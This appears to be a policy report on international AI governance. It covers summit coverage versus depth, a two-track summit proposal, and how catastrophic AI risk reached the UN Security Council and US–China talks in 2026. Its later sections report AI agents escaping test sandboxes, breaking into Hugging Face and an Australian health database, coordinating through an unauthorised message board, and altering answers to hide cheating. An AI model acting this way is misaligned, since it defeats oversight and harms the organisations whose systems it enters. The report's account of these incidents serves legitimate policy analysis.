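| 0.50 | 0.90 | 44% |

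In the top row, a few countries hold nearly all the risk. Sixty more members add 0.03 to coverage, so the original members should refuse to admit them if doing so would weaken the terms by more than about 3%. In the bottom row, it is worth compromising a great deal on the terms to include the extra members.

Coverage depends far more on which countries are members than on how many there are. A crude measure of coverage is the signatories' share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of it and China about 15%. By this measure, the Bletchley and New Delhi signatories covered at least 90%. The Seoul signatories, which did not include China, covered at most 85%. Because the United States did not sign in Paris, the 58 countries that did covered at most 25%.

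Defenders of breadth reply that these shares will not last. As capable models become cheaper to train and copy, more of the risk will arise in countries outside the original group. Suppose that the leading states cover 95% of the risk today but only 70% in ten years, while a broad group would cover 98% now and 95% then. Suppose too that the broad agreement has only 80% of the narrow one's depth.

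| Invented figures | Value today | Value in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow agreement, depth 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Broad agreement, depth 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The narrow agreement is better today, but not in ten years, when the broad one is better. If both periods matter equally, the narrow agreement is better overall. The later period would have to matter almost three times as much as the earlier one for the broad agreement to be the better choice. That weight isn't absurd, since future models may be much more dangerous than current ones.

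Starting narrow and widening later would beat both, with 0.95 now and 0.76 in ten years. This is close to what Downs and colleagues recommend. The approach fails if the states left out at first refuse to join later. If resentment kept enough of them away to hold coverage at 0.85, the wider agreement would be worth 0.68, slightly less than staying small. Much of the dispute over the agenda depends on whether these states would join later, and the two treaties offer conflicting evidence. India joined the ozone agreement five years late, when other governments offered it money and a share of control, but it never accepted the nuclear one.

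Multiplying coverage by depth is only a rough guide. If one reckless developer anywhere could cause a catastrophe, an agreement that covers 90% of the risk might be worth far less than 90% of a complete one. If half-strict safety tests would catch nothing, a broad agreement at half depth might be worth nothing. The New Delhi declaration doesn't oblige any government to act on severe risks, so its depth is close to zero, and no number of signatures could make it valuable for reducing those risks. It could still be useful as practice for later talks.

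### Two tracks and three hosts

Velasco and colleagues propose a compromise that would keep a strict core and a wide membership in the same summit series by dividing it into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI and bring together a core group of states, with leading AI companies as participants or observers. Track 2 would cover AI in the public interest and include many more countries. Any political declaration would concentrate on Track 1. The memo's 30 authors do not all endorse every recommendation.

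Their suggested criteria for Track 1 include a country's AI capabilities, its concentration of expert talent, its regulatory framework and whether it has jurisdiction over frontier developers. They name 15 possible countries, together with the EU:

- in Europe, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain
- in Asia and the Pacific, Australia, China, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea
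- elsewhere, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United States

The proposal has several advantages. With both the United States and China in the core, coverage would be high from the start, and 15 countries could negotiate more easily than 90. A government that dislikes the language on diversity or the environment could no longer cite it as a reason to reject a text on biological weapons. States with other priorities would still have a place to pursue them. Velasco and colleagues point out that poorer countries already discuss broader AI questions in global institutions, so a second universal forum would partly duplicate them.

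Velasco and colleagues propose keeping the agenda steady by having the previous, current and next hosts plan together under a multi-year roadmap, with a Track 1 committee deciding what goes on it. They take the idea from the EU, where three successive presidencies share an 18-month programme. A host that wanted to drop a subject would then have to explain why to the other two. But each host would keep the final say over what its summit produces, and three like-minded hosts could agree to neglect the same subject. There is little reason to think that France, India and Switzerland would have put thresholds at the centre if they had planned together from 2024.

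The obvious objection is that the proposal excludes too many countries. No African or Latin American country is on the suggested list, and 13 of the 28 Bletchley countries would lose the place they had in 2023. Velasco and colleagues anticipate the complaint about "a small club of rich countries" and propose to review the criteria periodically. But their rules would also give Track 1 members more power over the summits. Only Track 1 members could host, and they would choose every host. Switzerland is not on the list, so it could not have hosted the 2027 summit. Track 1 members would also make up the steering committee, which could propose which countries to invite to Track 2.

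A state can contribute to AI safety without having advanced AI capability, as Kenya does. It belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and took part in the joint test of AI agents in 2025, but it is not among the proposed core states, while several countries outside the network are. AI companies would be able to attend, and Google DeepMind, which employs two of the memo's authors, would be an obvious candidate. A Kenyan official might reasonably ask why a company that creates the risk should hear the discussion when a government that helps to measure it does not.

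Exclusion also has a practical drawback, because states outside the core now have alternatives, including China's planned World AI Cooperation Organization. Separate tracks could also prevent the bargain that makes a broad agenda useful, in which poorer countries accept safety duties in return for computing power and training. If Track 2 provides these benefits with no connection to Track 1, poorer countries have no reason to accept the duties, and the core has nothing left to offer them.

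Velasco and colleagues could fix much of this while keeping the small core. Their proposal could admit any state that accepts the core's obligations or contributes staff to joint tests, and let Track 2 countries elect a few members with full rights. A country could then earn a place by accepting inspections, and its benefits in Track 2 could grow with the duties it took on. These changes would make Track 1 larger and slower, so the extra members would have to add enough coverage to justify that. Kenya adds almost nothing to coverage today, so its case for a seat depends on the testing work it already does and on the chance that the risk will be spread much more widely in ten years.

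## How catastrophic risk returned to leaders' agendas in 2026

In February 2026, governments signed a declaration in New Delhi that names no severe risks from AI. Seven months later, the UN Security Council met to discuss the risk of losing control of advanced AI systems, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither the meeting nor the agreement came out of the AI summit series, and nobody had narrowed the wider AI agenda first.

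### What counts as a focusing event

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, wrote in the 1980s about focusing events, the crises and disasters that push a subject up a government's agenda. Thomas Birkland later defined the term more strictly. Under his definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or shows that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of the event at about the same time as officials.

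Kingdon thought that an event seldom changes policy by itself. A workable proposal must also be ready, and politicians must be willing to act on it before the opportunity passes, which it soon does. The US Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill bills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. With many old drafts to work from, Congress passed a law the next year.

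In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sealed environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The break-in is the best candidate for a focusing event in 2026 because it had an identifiable victim and suggested that worse could follow.

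### Geneva in July

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held early that month, gave little sign that catastrophic risk would return to leaders' agendas. The co-chairs left severe risks off their list of emerging agreements. Governments had met to exchange views, so they took on no new obligations.

But in September, much more prominent people backed two of the ideas that speakers had raised there: independent evaluation of models before release and a shared system for reporting AI incidents.

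### The Security Council and the General Assembly

The Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, but the Council had discussed AI several times before. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), Britain held the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and the United States convened the second in December 2024. South Korea arranged another for September 2025, and Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio among the expected speakers. AI stayed on the Council's agenda while summit hosts were turning away from risk.

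France used its rotating presidency of the Council that month to convene the meeting, which its foreign minister chaired. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, France justified involving the Council by arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would make AI a matter of international security.

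Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, briefed the Council's 15 members alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. He told them that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

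Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their proposals:

- Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are, along with fast, accurate incident reports. He also proposed secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share news of vulnerabilities.
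- Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He wanted systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. His third proposal combined common tests for misuse and loss of control with a notification system for serious incidents.

All three wanted governments to hear about incidents sooner, probably the least controversial request they could have made. Amodei's ban would also be easy to sign, since most states have renounced biological weapons under a 1972 convention. But the ban would add little unless someone could check what models can do, so his verification proposal is more important, though also harder to carry out.

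Three of the four speakers run AI companies and would be subject to any rules. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the behaviour he described. He noted that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, told the Council "They can," and rejected their claim that competition leaves them no choice.

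Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, was the least alarmed of the four. He wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and suggested making this mandatory. But he warned against science-fiction imagery and fear-based stories about AI, and thought the greatest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. He recommended more open-source AI, which is also his company's business.

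Governments disagreed much more than the speakers did. 尚 and 谭 (2026) summarise their positions in a Chinese-language report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. France urged countries to write common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary asked for transparency from companies and better protection against accidents, and China's ambassador wanted development and security to have equal weight. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who had rejected global governance of AI at New Delhi, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should decide on controls at national level.

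The United States and Russia can both veto a Council resolution, so a binding decision was never likely. The meeting was a briefing, where members listen and make statements, and none of these reports mentions a resolution or joint text.

The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 annual statements to the General Assembly, or about two thirds. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. Days before the session opened, the UN secretary-general named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

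The count does not separate catastrophic risk from other AI issues, so a leader who wanted cheaper computing power counted the same as one who feared losing control of AI. According to the UN, the main themes were control, accountability and fair access. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

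### The Washington summit

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from that same Wednesday until Friday, 25 September. He told his hosts that AI must always remain "under human control". Donald Trump had often dismissed the idea that AI might threaten humanity, and earlier that month he had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Altman attended the state dinner on Thursday with other technology executives.

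On Friday, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the two leaders had finished "without a formal AI agreement". A few hours later, the White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It said the two countries would hold a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for AI incidents. Kelly and colleagues were still right on the main point, because the leaders had agreed to talk and to warn each other, without limiting what either country may build or release.

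The two governments published slightly different accounts, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Washington called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and promised the next exchange "by November". China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place "in November", as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese government's announcement left it out.

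Officials had discussed AI before the leaders met. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). That round also covered tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council.

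AI was one item among many at the summit. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes a visit with more pomp than substance and lists Chinese purchases of American coal, lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and two pandas for an American zoo.

### October to December

The incident channel made little visible progress over the next two months. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff it, which incidents either side would have to report, or what should happen after a warning. Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but the Chinese summary of the plan mentioned neither.

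Trump and Xi met again two days later at a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

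AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the leaders had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That seems to go further than Joe Biden and Xi did in November 2024, when they affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from a general weighing the options to an operator with a few seconds to press a button, and Bessent was describing a conversation, not a published text.

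It is unclear whether the separate exchange due in November took place, or whether the two governments count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as that exchange.

### What prompted the change

The order of events rules out some explanations, at least as complete ones.

| 2026 | AI incidents and warnings | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI agents are involved in an incident at RubyGems, which hosts software packages | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start new AI safety talks |
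| June | An OpenAI model enters the Australian health statistics system | |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | First UN Global Dialogue |
| September, before the UN meeting | An Anthropic researcher resigns; Amodei and Altman slow development | First US–China AI dialogue, during trade talks |
| 23–25 September | Australia discloses the June incident | Security Council meeting; Washington summit |

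The incidents are the best-supported explanation for what happened at the Security Council. Bengio built his speech around them, and Delangue spoke about the one that affected his company. The UN's scientific panel had just published an account of how OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

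No French official quoted in the reports gives the incidents as the reason for the meeting. France's turn as president happened to fall in September, when ministers gather in New York, and South Korea had used the same month a year earlier for a debate on AI. The timing can explain why there was a high-level meeting on AI, but the incidents better explain why it focused on loss of control.

These events explain less about Washington, because the US and China had already agreed in May to begin new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in may still have affected the outcome of the talks, since the two governments ended up with a channel specifically for incidents, but nobody involved has said so publicly.

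Warnings from laboratory staff came later still. ABC News reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September over what he saw as reckless risks, and that one of the company's leading safety researchers put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%. Amodei then announced a precautionary slowdown, and Altman also scaled back development. ABC News says the executives' remarks "helped set the stage" for the summit. The two governments had planned their dialogue since spring, so the remarks cannot have started it, though they probably drew journalists and voters to the subject. They also do not seem to have persuaded Trump, who was still playing down the need to slow development.

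Growing cyber capabilities are hard to separate from the incidents, because the break-ins also showed what the models could do. France named cyber expertise first in its case to the Council. A week before the summit ended, OpenAI had not yet been forced to explain the Australian case publicly, so much of the evidence governments could discuss openly came from Hugging Face.

Rivalry may have mattered as much as fear of a catastrophe. The former American officials in Chow's report valued the talks for the insight they would give Washington into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government can want that information without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a disaster, but that strong joint action is very difficult because of the value they place on AI for competition.

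### What the episode does to the displacement argument

In September 2026, delegations raised access and accountability alongside control, and far more of them talked about AI than in 2022. The Security Council was able to discuss loss of control without any government having to drop adoption from its agenda. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the displacement argument, which assumes that attention to AI is fixed, so more talk about jobs and access leaves less for catastrophic risk.

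A president can, however, add a sentence about AI to a speech without taking an official away from other work, while defining a reportable incident would occupy several specialists for months. The Assembly count therefore doesn't show whether negotiating capacity is scarce. The US–China channel would be a better test, and it had no announced staff almost two months after the leaders agreed to it.

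France's behaviour fits the view that hosts choose topics that interest them. It left companies' safety promises off the main programme at the Paris summit in February 2025, then convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety of frontier systems 19 months later. The number of French diplomats did not grow much in between, but the news changed, and perhaps the government's view of the risk did too. However, a Security Council meeting also calls for a security subject, unlike a summit for investors.

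The US government's behaviour changed less. Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", much as he had said in New Delhi. But the administration was willing to discuss AI risks bilaterally with China. Lucia Velasco had suggested before the Indian summit that the US might be more open in a small group.

Catastrophic risk therefore returned mostly in small or specialised settings. This supports critics such as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wanted dedicated channels for security instead of more space at the summits, and is awkward for defenders of a broad agenda. Most of the 90 countries that had signed in New Delhi were not at either meeting, so any goodwill the summit created had no obvious effect on the result. Those countries might matter later if the two powers ever ask others to report incidents too.

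But American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue within a broader trade negotiation, which already had regular meetings, senior ministers and a reason for both sides to attend. The crowded agenda may have helped in this case, because a separate forum on catastrophic risk would have needed all of that from scratch.

The arrangement also has a drawback that the displacement argument would predict. Bessent is responsible for both the American side of the incident channel and difficult tariff talks. If the trade talks take up his team's time, or break down, the AI work could stop. If the November exchange turned out to have slipped because officials were busy with tariffs, that would be a clearer case of displacement than anything at the AI summits. No one has reported that, and distrust over chips would be an equally plausible reason for a delay.

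### What was ready for leaders to adopt

Kingdon's theory suggests that the earlier drift could have done a different kind of harm. Even if leaders' attention can return quickly, they may have nothing finished to sign. The speakers' proposals offer a rough way to check whether this was the case.

| Proposal to the Security Council | Earlier work governments could use | Known result by early December 2026 |
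|---|---|---|
| Shared definition and reporting of incidents | No common definition from the summits | A planned US–China channel, with no public definition |
| Common tests for dangerous models | Joint exercises and first guidance from the safety institutes | Pre-release checks on the expected American agenda |
| Ban on using AI for biological weapons | The 1972 convention and the Seoul ministers' description of the danger | None announced |
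| Verification of commitments between states | Little from the summits | None announced |

The lack of preparation is easiest to see in the incident channel. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

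If an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and entered a hospital network in Shanghai, the United States might report this as soon as the agents left the company's systems, when they reached a foreign network, or only once they did damage. Reporting early would produce many false alarms, but if the United States reported late, Chinese officials might find the agents themselves and have to guess who sent them.

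The risk thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul in 2024 would have helped only partly with this, because they would have covered what a model can do, and a rule for reporting incidents has to cover what a model has actually done. China also did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement, so American officials could not simply have presented finished thresholds as common ground. Still, if the two governments had already argued over the meaning of "severe", they would presumably have needed less time to agree on when to contact each other.

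Other early work proved more useful. Governments at Bletchley had backed Bengio's scientific report, and by 2026 he was an obvious person to brief the Council. The safety institutes had learned how to compare test results, which any common standard would require. But their joint exercises had not covered biological weapons, and their first guidance left out tests of agents, the kind of system behind that summer's break-ins.

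More preparation might have made no difference at the Security Council, where the United States and Russia opposed international control however good the draft was. It would probably have helped most in the talks between the United States and China, because both governments had agreed to set something up but not what it would be.
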